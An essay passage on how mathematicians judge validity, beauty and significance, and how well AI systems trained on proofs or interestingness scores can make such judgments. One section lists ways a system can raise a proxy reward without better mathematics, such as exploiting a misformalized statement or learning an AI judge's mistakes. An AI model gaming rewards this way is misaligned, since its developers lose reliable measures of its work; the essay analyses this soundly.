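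These are small studies of elementary material, but similar disputes occur in research. The sociologist Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters from peer review. He found that referees can disagree about whether an argument is a proof, particularly about whether its gaps are substantial. Expert graders had the same difficulty in 2026, when they spent two days at Harvard assessing AI solutions to research problems for a project called First Proof. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which is the standard for a journal's "accept with minor revisions". Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline.

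### Why a dispute about validity can end

In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, were inconsistent. If he had been right, 0 = 1 would have been provable from those axioms. His claim contradicted what nearly all mathematicians believe, but the dispute was soon over. Tao and others pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson agreed and withdrew his claim.

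Klowden and Tao use this case to explain why mathematicians can reach consensus on validity. Nearly all mathematicians accept the same foundations. If two people disagree about whether B follows from A, the doubter can ask for the steps in between, and then for the steps between those. In principle, they eventually reach steps small enough to check directly against the axioms and rules of logic. A proof assistant carries out this procedure to the end. For the calculus argument, a strict reader could ask for a proof that the areas approach the right limit, and a lenient reader could write one. They might still disagree about whether the original text should be called a proof, but they would agree about the mathematics.

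The procedure works only if somebody carries it out. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem about sums of whole numbers. Scholze and Jakob Stix objected in 2018 that a crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. The dispute continued because the two sides could not agree on a more detailed version of that step. Most papers never get such scrutiny. Klowden and Tao acknowledge that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking and that mistakes in the literature are common.

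Someone who finds a proof ugly can also ask for reasons, and may change their mind after hearing them. But there are no agreed axioms of beauty, so they can always ask for further reasons.

### Rating the beauty of one proof

Mathematicians describe proofs with dozens of adjectives, many of which overlap. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) used a method from personality research to study how these adjectives are related. More than 200 mathematicians each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied mainly along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Neither "beautiful" nor "elegant" was closely related to "simple", although writers have long linked mathematical beauty to simplicity.

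Each participant had chosen a different proof, so the study could not measure agreement. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 112 mathematicians therefore rated the same one. It proves that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them:

1. Consider every line through at least two of the points, together with every point that is not on that line. Choose the line and the point P that are closest together.
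2. Suppose the line contains three or more of the points. Drop a perpendicular from P to the line. At least two of the points on the line are on the same side of its foot, though one of them may be at the foot itself.
3. Draw a new line through P and the farther of those two points. The nearer point is closer to this new line than P was to the original one. For example, if P is 1 unit above the line and the two points are 1 and 2 units from the foot, the nearer point is only about 0.45 units from the new line.
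4. This contradicts the choice in step 1, so the original line contains exactly two of the points.

The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection by Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler named after an imaginary book of perfect proofs that Erdős liked to talk about. The collection calls this proof "simply the best", but 60.4 percent of the participants scored it below the midpoint of 12 on an aesthetic scale from 4 to 20, while 31.5 percent scored it above.

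A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups. The largest, with 51 people, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 36 gave it low scores on everything, especially aesthetics. The remaining 25 thought it useful but neither attractive nor precise. Neither research area nor career stage predicted a person's ratings.

This is strong evidence of disagreement about one proof, but the aesthetic score is an imperfect measure of beauty. It combined the ratings for "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", and someone could find a short argument about points and lines beautiful without calling it profound.

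Reputation also affects the ratings. In a later experiment with 203 mathematicians, reported in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein told half of them where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who were told the source gave the proof higher aesthetic ratings than those who were not, but the information made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings. Erdős worked mostly in pure mathematics, so pure mathematicians are more likely to know that they are supposed to admire proofs from the Book.

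### Ranking instead of rating

Two mathematicians can have the same taste in proofs and still give different marks. Suppose one gives three proofs 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and the other gives them 6, 4 and 2. They disagree about every mark but rank the proofs in the same order. An experiment that uses only one proof can detect the difference in marks but not the agreement about order.

Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, avoided this problem by showing people two equations at a time and asking which was more beautiful. The participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates in mathematics. Each made 20 choices among pairs drawn from 20 equations. A standard statistical model then gave every equation a score β for each group. According to the model, a person prefers equation i to equation j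 with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

so equal scores mean a coin toss.

To measure agreement within a group, Sa and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 12 people from it, scored the equations separately for each set and correlated the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The averages were between 0.70 and 0.72 for all three groups. The scores of the British mathematicians also had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the Chinese mathematicians and 0.78 with those of the undergraduates. Here are some of the ranks:

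| Equation | British mathematicians | Chinese mathematicians | British undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π²/6 = 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Pythagoras's theorem, a² + b² = c² | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The derivative of e^x is e^x | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Triangle inequality, ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey | 18 | 19 | 12 |
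| Second Bianchi identity, from the theory of curved spaces | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The two groups of mathematicians agreed most about the highest- and lowest-ranked equations. Both groups put the same four equations at the top, and the three that the British ranked lowest were all among the Chinese group's bottom four. The most striking disagreement was over the derivative of e^x, which the British ranked fifth.

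Group rankings can also hide a lot of disagreement between individuals, as the scores from the British mathematicians show. Euler's identity scored 2.391 and the Bianchi identity −1.461, so the model predicts that 98 percent of them would prefer Euler's identity. Pythagoras's theorem, at 0.764, ranked six places above the triangle inequality, at −0.046, but the model predicts that only 69 percent would prefer Pythagoras. Two mathematicians picked at random would therefore agree on that pair about 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. The predicted split between Pythagoras's theorem and its neighbour in the ranking, the derivative of e^x, is 52 to 48.

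Individual mathematicians are not fully consistent either. In a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and colleagues, which Sa and colleagues summarize, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations for beauty, then again two to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61. Part of the difference came from a change in the rating scale from 11 points to 3, but the ratings of some equations changed a lot.

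Equations are easier to compare than proofs, so Sa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 British mathematicians and eight proofs. The measure of agreement fell only slightly, to 0.64. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked first.

Fame may explain some of this agreement. In 1990 David Wells published a poll in which 68 readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* rated the beauty of 24 theorems. Euler's identity, his formula for polyhedra and the infinitude of primes ranked high, and Wells wondered whether readers found the winners beautiful or had learned to call them beautiful. In a later study, 20 mathematics students and 20 other students sorted 64 equations by beauty, and both groups ranked familiar equations higher. Sa and colleagues did not measure familiarity, so they could not rule out this explanation.

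Shorter equations did tend to rank higher. Among British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the range. This seems to contradict *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, but counting an equation's symbols is a cruder measure of simplicity than a mathematician's judgment of a proof. Readers in Wells's poll marked some theorems down for lacking a short proof and others for being too easy.

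Mathematicians agree even more closely about which proofs explain best, at least when the proofs are very simple. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers University to compare nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each made 20 comparisons, choosing the proof that better explained why this is true. The measure of agreement was 0.88 in Auckland, 0.91 at Rutgers and 0.95 for the two groups combined.

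The highest-rated proof was a short piece of prose that rearranges the equation and factorizes it. A two-column version of the same argument, with every step spelled out, scored much lower. Judging by the scores, about 85 percent of the mathematicians would prefer the prose. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hinders expert readers. A visual proof, which reshapes a cube into a box, came second to last, although philosophers often use pictures as examples of explanatory proofs. This was only one picture, so the result does not discredit visual proofs in general. Every participant also knew how to factorize a cubic, and opinions might differ more about a proof that only specialists can follow.

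People without mathematical training share some of these aesthetic responses. Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked mathematicians, mathematics students and laypeople how similar mathematical arguments were to paintings and pieces of classical music. Participants agreed more often than chance would predict. In another part of the research, people rated arguments and artworks for beauty and for nine other qualities, most of them adapted from Hardy's *Apology*. According to Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art*, elegance was the best predictor of beauty for both. But agreement above chance can still be weak, and people can agree that an argument resembles a painting without agreeing that either is beautiful.

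### Evidence about significance

Researchers have studied significance much less than beauty. The editors and referee reports in Greiffenhagen's study show that referees disagree about the importance of results, but not how often. The rankings of equations suggest that most disagreement will be over results of similar merit. Hardly anyone would rate the fact about 8712 and 9801 above the Riemann hypothesis, but an editor usually has to choose between papers much closer in merit. If judgments of significance behave like judgments of beauty, two referees could easily make opposite choices between such papers. None of these studies tested this directly.

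Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems mathematicians single out in formal libraries and in papers, rather than asking for their opinions. The study modelled each way of singling out theorems as a set of weights on features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the subfields it draws on. One shared set of weights accounted for most of the pattern, and it partly carried over from one formal library to another. The rest depended more on particular practices and authors than on subfields.

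That is the best evidence here that mathematicians share a sense of what is interesting. It also suggests that differences between individuals may matter more than the contrast between fields that Gowers described. But a library's author may single out a theorem because other files use it or because it has a famous name, and neither reason shows that the theorem is significant.

A good test of early judgments would compare referees' grades for newly submitted papers with how much mathematicians use the results 20 years later. None of these studies did that. Individual forecasts have been mixed. Gowers was right that a better bound on R(k) would bring a new technique, but Hardy was wrong that number theory had no use in war. Prizes would be difficult to test in the same way, because a prize draws attention to a result and may itself lead mathematicians to use it more.

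AI has made it harder to separate a result's value from the work behind it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become, over the previous couple of months, less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all responses came in before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

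Some of the survey's written answers bear on the value of AI results, though the survey did not ask people to grade particular ones. One respondent worried that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours, because a model could now probably prove many of the results from a single prompt. Another wanted the community to reject proofs from AI companies until the companies had written them up better and cited the relevant techniques. A third had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and wrote "I am not proud of them," despite thinking the results were nice and the papers good for a CV.

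## How well can AI systems make these judgments?

AI systems do well above chance at predicting some of mathematicians' choices, such as which theorems in Mathlib count as main results. In the same tests, they did little better than chance on definitions. They have also supplied the main ideas for important proofs, but mathematicians who use them complain that they explain things badly. Training probably accounts for part of this uneven record, because a computer can check whether a model's proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

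### Training on proofs and training on taste

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task many times and making it more likely to repeat the choices that earned a reward. Formal proofs suit this method. Suppose a model writes 16 attempts at a theorem and the kernel accepts three. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like those three. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the process for millions of statements. The model may exploit a misformalized statement, but checking each proof term takes little compute and the result is almost always right.

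No program returns a pass or fail for "this conjecture deserves years of work", and the real answer may take decades to emerge. Developers therefore need a substitute they can measure now. Every substitute has the weakness that a system can raise its score without producing better mathematics:

| Substitute | How to score well without the quality |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | Write persuasively about a fashionable topic |
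| Citations | State a convenient fact that many papers have to quote |
| Brevity | Leave out steps the reader needs |
| Later reuse | Prove something trivial, such as n + 0 = n, that countless proofs use |
| An AI judge's verdict | Learn what the judge likes, including its mistakes |

Good mathematics can also score badly. Gangloff's example is a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many existing proofs. It has great value, but it would score zero on a measure of novelty.

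### Scoring a concept by formula

Programs that invent mathematical concepts have needed some measure of interest since the 1970s. An early one, AM, relied on 243 rules written by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tested five simpler formulas from HR, a program from 2000:

- *Comprehensibility* is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept.
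- *Applicability* is the share of tested cases that are examples of the concept.
- *Parsimony* is 1 divided by the number of values in each example. "Prime" scores 1, because an example is a single number, and "divides" scores ½, because an example is a pair such as (2, 6).
- *Productivity* is the share of concepts in the theory whose construction uses this one.
- *Novelty* depends on the share of concepts that have exactly the same examples. A low share means that the concept is new.

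Suppose a program starts with the relation "a divides b" and tests its concepts on the numbers from 1 to 10. It can build "even" in one step, by setting a to 2. It can build "prime" in two steps, by counting the divisors of b and then requiring the count to be 2. Combining these concepts into "even and prime" takes one more step, for a total of four.

| Concept | Steps | Comprehensibility | Examples from 1 to 10 | Applicability | Sum |
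|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prime | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Even and prime | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The highest score goes to "divisible by 1", which is true of every number. Scoring productivity as well might not help, because the program can raise that score by building "even and divisible by 1", "prime and divisible by 1" and so on. Measuring novelty would catch these combinations, since "even and divisible by 1" has the same examples as "even". But novelty alone is a poor guide, because most new combinations are pointless.

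Tsoukalas and colleagues used each of the five formulas to guide a program that built definitions, made conjectures and tried to prove them. They counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook the program rediscovered in 60 seconds. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found an average of 4.4 items when it chose at random. It found 8.6 with comprehensibility, the best of the five formulas, and 5.9 with an equal mixture of all five.

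They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write new scoring formulas as short programs. The system tested each formula, kept the best and asked the model to improve them, for 64 rounds. The resulting formulas found 24.0 items on average, though the number varied a lot between runs. Their advantage was much smaller when the system started with only zero, "the next number" and equality, where they found 9.6 items, against 8.2 for comprehensibility.

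The learned formulas are clearly better at rediscovering what is in a textbook. But training rewarded only items on a list taken from the textbook, so a brilliant concept missing from it would have received no reward. The best formulas also gave equality too high a score, and the program filled its theory with redundant statements about it. In some runs the program discovered primes, but by then the theory had grown so large that the program could do little with them.

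A successor, *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (March 2026), describes a system that rediscovered homology, the modern way of counting the holes in a shape. Homology is a much more sophisticated concept than a prime, but again the target was known. The paper says there is still little evidence that AI can formulate interesting questions and definitions of its own.

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other measures, which apply to theorems. "Interest" is the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, so a 10-symbol statement with a 500-symbol proof scores 50. "Taste" is the length of a piece of mathematics after replacing defined terms with their definitions until none remain, divided by its length as written. A high ratio means that the definitions save a lot of writing.

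If interest is measured by the ratio of a theorem's proof length to its statement length, uninteresting theorems can score highly. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that, in a rich enough consistent system, any proof of this statement has a length at least proportional to √k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the statement is still short, but its proof needs something like 10⁵⁰ symbols. Despite this huge ratio, the theorem is a logical curiosity, and every other k gives a similar one.

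Their remedy borrows from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It ranks a theorem higher the more often a random walk through the library visits it. Each step usually goes from a theorem to one it relies on, but sometimes jumps to a random theorem, favoring those with high compression scores. The curiosity above would lose much of its advantage because hardly anything depends on it, although its huge score could still draw many of the random jumps.

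None of this helps with a conjecture, which has no proof to measure. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that compression measures in general can be used only after someone has done the work. It proposes defining interestingness as a forecast, based on past experience, of how much compression is still to come. This is closer to what a mathematician does when choosing a problem, but the quantity has to be predicted rather than calculated.

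### Comparing the scores with mathematicians' choices

Gangloff's study of theorems mathematicians single out also tested how well computed features and an AI judge predict those choices. One feature is the length of the chain of earlier results that the proof depends on. The judge, usually the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant mathematicians would find each result. Each figure below is the chance that a method ranks a result mathematicians picked above one they did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

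| Choice to predict | Computed features | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorems of Mathlib files | 0.783 | 0.759 |
| Results that authors state in a paper's introduction | 0.626 | 0.669 |
| Results that later papers cite | 0.569 | 0.591 |
| Main definitions of Mathlib files | 0.609 | 0.549 |

For the main theorems, the ratio of proof length to statement length alone scored only 0.685, well below the full set of 15 features. The features and the judge together scored 0.813, so each provided information the other lacked. The judge received only the statements of these theorems, and its score rose by a few points when it also received the proofs.

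The judge might have remembered which results became famous. To check, Gangloff tested it on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, and it did slightly better on them than on older papers. But it had an advantage on curated lists of theorems, which Gangloff attributes to its knowledge of commonly taught and surveyed results. An agent exploring new mathematics could not rely on that knowledge.

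Definitions were much harder to judge. The best single guide was how often later work used a definition, with a score of 0.677, but this is unknown when the definition is new. For theorems, adding later use to the other features made no difference. This supports the view that a definition's value depends on what it makes possible, as with the Legendre symbol. A stronger model might foresee some of those uses by trying to prove theorems with the definition, which the judge in this experiment did not do.

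Choosing how to state a theorem was also difficult. For 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote less interesting versions, such as special cases and weaker statements. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first 45 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random choice. It could often tell that a theorem was important but still choose the wrong version to state.

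*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compares human and AI judgments more directly. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics rated how interesting they found problems based on American school contests, from 0 to 100. They had to think about each problem for at least a minute, and the experiment excluded anyone who rated "What is 28 + 13?" above 90. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

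The models' average ratings explained 48 to 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings across problems. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two halves, one half's averages explained 72 percent of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people could. These percentages are rough because there were only 18 problems.

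The models did worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Suppose half the people give a problem 20 and half give it 80. A model that always answers 50 gets the average right, but each of its ratings is 30 points from anyone's. By a measure of this kind, two random halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while the models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the people. A mixture of four models was as close to the people as the two halves were to each other.

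The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also tended to equate interesting with difficult. Their ratings of a problem's difficulty explained at least 90 percent of the variation in their ratings of how interesting it was, compared with an average of 47 percent for the people. A model that rates problems this way would undervalue a result like the infinitude of primes, whose proof takes a few lines.

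The most worrying result for training is that AI judges were least reliable on problems written by AI. Three models wrote 90 problems, which Mishra and colleagues checked for validity and split into five batches. Thirty new participants rated problems from two of the batches, and each model's problems averaged about 60 out of 100. The models could therefore write problems that people enjoyed, but they could not reliably predict which ones. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, which could have been due to chance. A system trained to score well with such a judge would be writing problems of this same kind.

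Contest problems differ greatly from research problems. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limit measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. The studies show which judgments were hard for models from 2024 and 2025. The ranking of those judgments by difficulty may stay accurate for longer than the scores.

### Picking out what matters and explaining it

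Epoch AI found in November 2026 that newer models reused existing ideas in research tasks and struggled to pick out the key findings. The tasks were not pure mathematics, so the result may not apply to identifying the key lemma of a proof.

Mathematicians describe a similar weakness in exposition. Idrissi, who often uses language models in research, finds that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. Each paragraph looks reasonable, but the text as a whole lacks direction. *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), an account by another practising mathematician, calls them poor explainers but good "sanity checkers", because they can detect that something is wrong with a statement or find an easy counterexample. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. Their objections save time, but their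 agreement is weak evidence that an argument is correct, because different models make some of the same errors.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) looked for signs of judgment in Lean code. Suppose a proof needs the same 50-step argument in five places. Proving it once as a lemma and reusing it saves nearly 200 steps. Aryal calculated how much each proof could save this way and how much it did save. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73 percent of the possible saving, but proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's October release achieved only 31 percent. Part of the gap came from automated tactics. Among proofs without them, the figures were 86 and 55 percent.

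Intermediate claims also made 40 percent of the AI-written proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13 percent of proofs in Mathlib. This suggests that the system was not good at choosing which facts to state as lemmas. But Mathlib is a demanding comparison, since its reviewers want proofs that other people can reuse. A claim used only once can also make a proof easier to follow by marking a stage in the argument, even if it makes the proof longer.

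People have to make up for these weaknesses, and they may not have time. Gusev and Bernal Neira told swarms of AI agents to make "real, correct, useful progress" in several fields of science and engineering, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers estimated a full review would take them months. Fresh agents had reviewed every result, but the researchers still did not know how much of the work was new or useful.

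### Counterexamples, new ideas and new theories

The AI results that first made headlines in 2026 were often counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers's August essay is about the difference between the two. A proof that something is always true has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single object that can be found by repeated guessing. That suits a system that can try many candidates and test each one.

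Two of the ten results that prompted the essay show how far the idea extends. One was the first non-sofic group, a single object with a property that nobody had found in a group before. The other concerns how many people are needed to guarantee that some three are all related to each other in the same way. R(3) is that number when there are two relationships, knowing and not knowing each other. OpenAI's model proved that with k relationships the number grows faster than any exponential function of k, a result Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. The theorem covers every k, but proving that the number is large only requires showing that a large set of people without such a trio exists.

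Gowers wrote that models can prove difficult statements, not only find examples. Later results support him, since only about a fifth of those in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

Avigad and colleagues praised two AI results for adding to understanding, and the ideas in them came about in different ways. One is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitable square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found one that does, using class field towers, a construction from algebraic number theory. According to nine mathematicians whose paper Gangloff cites, the ideas were, in hindsight, all in the literature. The new part was seeing that they applied to this problem, and human mathematicians often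 become famous for that kind of connection.

The other result came from Anthropic in August. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that an employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude produced more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of about 42 percent, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument.

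To get the partial result, Claude had to exercise some judgment about methods when it decided which of its 600 ideas deserved more work. Recognizing that the result mattered was easier. Mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so 66 was clearly better than 42, but they have no similar scale for judging a new definition.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song divided the work with AI in a similar way for their November 2026 paper on minimum spanning trees, the shortest ways to connect all the points of a network. They report that the main ideas came from AI and that they simplified and clarified the argument.

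Weatherall and Wolfson's summary of Yehuda Rav's views includes the claim that automated provers are not the kind of thing that can have new ideas. These cases count against that claim. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* makes a narrower claim that is harder to refute, that models have not yet developed conceptually new theories or structures, though it expects that they will, probably sooner rather than later. Idrissi has likewise seen little sustained theory-building, and little ability to decide which results a paper should be organized around. For both the unit distance conjecture and the zeros of the zeta function, people had already posed the problem and defined its terms. A system would refute the narrower claim if it did the equivalent of inventing ideals and got mathematicians to use them.

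### Can a model learn a taste that keeps changing?

In Weatherall and Wolfson's view, the value of proofs lies in a whole process of argument and repair. This suggests an objection to training models on mathematicians' preferences, which came out of the same process and are still changing. A model that predicts these preferences perfectly has learned the current result of the process, but not how to continue it. In 1800, such a model could have dismissed the Legendre symbol, as a reasonable mathematician could have.

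Gangloff's data show that this matters less over short periods. A model fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 predicted which results authors would feature in papers from 2025 and 2026 almost exactly as well as one fitted to the recent papers. In another test, a model was given only the contents of Mathlib's curated lists at a certain date and ranked the theorems not yet on them. The theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87 to 89 percent of the others. However, most of the additions were well-known theorems, so the test is better evidence of how curators fill gaps than of where mathematics is going.

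The natural reply is that mathematicians also learn taste from examples, so learning this way cannot by itself disqualify a judge. Students absorb their teachers' preferences, and pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly after learning that it came from *Proofs from the Book*. Gangloff accepts that agreement among mathematicians may reflect only what they have learned to value together.

The reply is right about where taste begins, but mathematicians also revise their taste when their work surprises them. Topologists changed their minds about picture frames and hollow cubes because these "monsters" turned out to explain Euler's formula. A model with fixed preferences cannot change its mind this way, however good the examples it learned from, but a system that tries out definitions and updates its preferences based on the results might. Gangloff similarly suggests that an exploring agent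 could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

Judging a concept by its uses works only if those uses come from outside the system. A program that scores "divisible by 1" by how often its own later concepts use it can inflate the score without limit by defining more such concepts. Requiring the definition to help with problems that mathematicians already care about makes the score harder to inflate, but the choice of problems then depends again on present taste. Mathematicians are in much the same position. Dedekind's ideals were first valued for restoring unique factorization, which number theorists already wanted, and only later for their use in questions that nobody had asked before.

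## In what ways do these judgments resemble ethical ones?

Mathematicians give reasons for preferring one definition or conjecture to another, but they have no agreed procedure for deciding from those reasons which is better. People argue about right and wrong in much the same way. This suggests that judging mathematics is like judging conduct, both in how people reach their judgments and in what they ought to do as a result. The comparison applies to questions of value, such as whether ideals were worth defining, and not to questions a proof can settle, such as whether 7 is prime.

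### Several values and no formula

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm they have caused and helping others. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at noon, and on the way you could stop to help the victims of an accident. Ross thought you should probably stop. But he denied that any formula ranks the duties, and a more serious promise might change the verdict.

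Mathematicians also weigh values that conflict. One is *purity*, which a proof has if it uses only ideas close to the theorem. *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* (Arana 2014) discusses a pure and an impure proof of this result about evenly spaced sequences. Szemerédi's proof is pure because it proves a combinatorial theorem by combinatorial means, but it is so intricate that he included a flow chart. Gowers's proof is impure because it uses Fourier analysis, but it gives better estimates of how far one has to look for a sequence, and nobody has a common measure for comparing that advantage with purity.

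Mathematicians seldom discuss such values in the abstract. The logician Harvey Friedman wrote to the philosopher Penelope Maddy that he had never heard them talk about what good mathematics is in general, and that they usually compared particular developments in particular areas (Friedman (2014), in *Math Depth/Maddy*). Tao's list of about twenty virtues is an exception, but it assigns them no weights. This is close to Ross's picture, in which the final verdict depends on judging the particular case.

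These judgments are less like ethical ones in what people are weighing. If you stop to help at an accident and keep a friend waiting, you still owe your friend an explanation. Gowers's choice to use Fourier analysis left him with no such obligation to anyone.

### Is "deep" like "cruel"?

Some words both describe and evaluate. When we call someone courageous, we say that they faced danger and praise them for it. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, a term Bernard Williams made familiar in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", and also gives examples from outside ethics, such as "dogmatic" and "gaudy".

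"Deep" looks like a thick concept. Arana found more than a hundred articles in the *Annals of Mathematics* since the 1920s that use it, but no agreed account of what it describes. He tried four accounts on Szemerédi's theorem, which mathematicians widely call deep:

| A theorem is deep if … | Why the account seems to fit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| very talented people proved it | Four Fields medallists made major contributions | Talented people also prove trivial theorems |
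| its proof takes great labour | Every known proof is laborious | Someone could find an easy proof tomorrow |
| it leads to important results | Green and Tao used it to find evenly spaced primes | Importance depends on people's interests |
| it finds order where its premises supply little | The set can be almost any dense collection of numbers | Some deep theorems are not like this |

The last problem involves two theorems about elliptic curves and modular forms, both of which Arana considers deep. The first is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients comes from a modular form, and the second attaches elliptic curves to modular forms. If depth means that the conclusion describes something much more orderly than the premise does, two theorems that run in opposite directions cannot both be deep.

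The second account also faces an awkward historical case. Hardy's example of depth was the prime number theorem, which describes the density of the primes and was proved using methods from the theory of functions. Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved it without those methods. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, wonders whether this would have changed Hardy's mind. If depth depends on the methods a theorem needs, the theorem is less deep than Hardy thought.

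"Deep" clearly praises a theorem but describes it only vaguely. "Cruel" is easier to define, since most speakers would agree that it involves indifference to suffering or pleasure in it. But "deep" still has some descriptive content. In Gangloff's study, simple computed features did much better than chance at predicting which theorems mathematicians single out, so someone with no mathematical taste could follow part of the pattern.

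Philosophers also disagree about what evaluative words express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, non-cognitivists hold that these words mainly express attitudes such as approval, which are neither true nor false, while cognitivists hold that they express beliefs. The same question arises when a mathematician calls a theorem deep.

### Adjusting principles to cases

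Nelson Goodman wrote in the 1950s that we justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend. John Rawls applied this idea to justice in 1971 and called the goal *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgments fit together.

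Lakatos's pupils did something similar with Euler's formula for polyhedra, and their responses to the picture frame have close moral counterparts. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, and a murderer asks them where their friend is hiding. They could give up the principle. They could say that a false answer to a murderer is not really a lie, which is monster-barring. They could add an exception for murderers, which is exception-barring. Or they could ask why lying is wrong. If lying is wrong because it abuses a trust the listener is entitled to, the principle should apply only where the listener is entitled to that trust. This is like lemma-incorporation, because the new condition comes from the argument for the principle.

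Cases constrain principles more tightly in mathematics than in ethics. Once people agree how to count a picture frame's corners, edges and faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 0, whatever anyone would prefer. The verdict that one may lie to a murderer to protect the intended victim is itself a moral judgment, and Immanuel Kant rejected it.

People also revise moral and legal concepts for a purpose, as topologists did when they redefined "polyhedron". In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare patients dead if they were in an irreversible coma with no brain activity, even if machines kept their hearts beating. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the need to settle disputes about organ transplants. A poor definition has more serious consequences in medicine, where patients could die, than in topology, where mathematicians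 lose some theorems.

### Feedback, harm and obligation

Mathematicians can test a definition by what they later prove with it, as when Artin's reciprocity law vindicated the Legendre symbol. People also give feedback on moral principles by living under them and reporting what happens, but someone has to use moral standards to decide whether the results are good.

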